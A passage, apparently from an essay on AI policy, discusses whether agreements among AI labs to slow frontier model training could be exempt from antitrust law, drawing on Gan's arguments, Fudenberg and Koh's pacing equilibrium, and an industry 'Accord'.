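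Supporters of an exemption can reply that these companies would be limiting a risk to everyone, whereas an ordinary cartel makes its members richer at everyone else's expense. Gan argues for treating agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements on price or output. The Justice Department already judges some joint research and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A plain promise to train models more slowly is less certain to qualify.

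Government intervention could protect the leading companies, as critics also worry, but that depends on the rule. A ban on new training runs would preserve every company's position, while a limit only on labs at the frontier would let others catch up and make the industry more competitive for a time. The effect would be similar to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the leader waits while the follower catches up.

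A company may still decide on its own to slow down or to stay out of a bidding war for researchers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can slow down without any agreement if each expects the other to respond in kind. Talking is the easiest way to form such expectations, but it can create legal difficulties. A law firm that Gan cites says the regular meetings promised in the Accord might raise antitrust concerns, even though their stated subject is safety standards.

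If Congress limited every lab's speed, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but those steps are the controls and audits. Turning them into law would leave each company free to train as fast as it liked.
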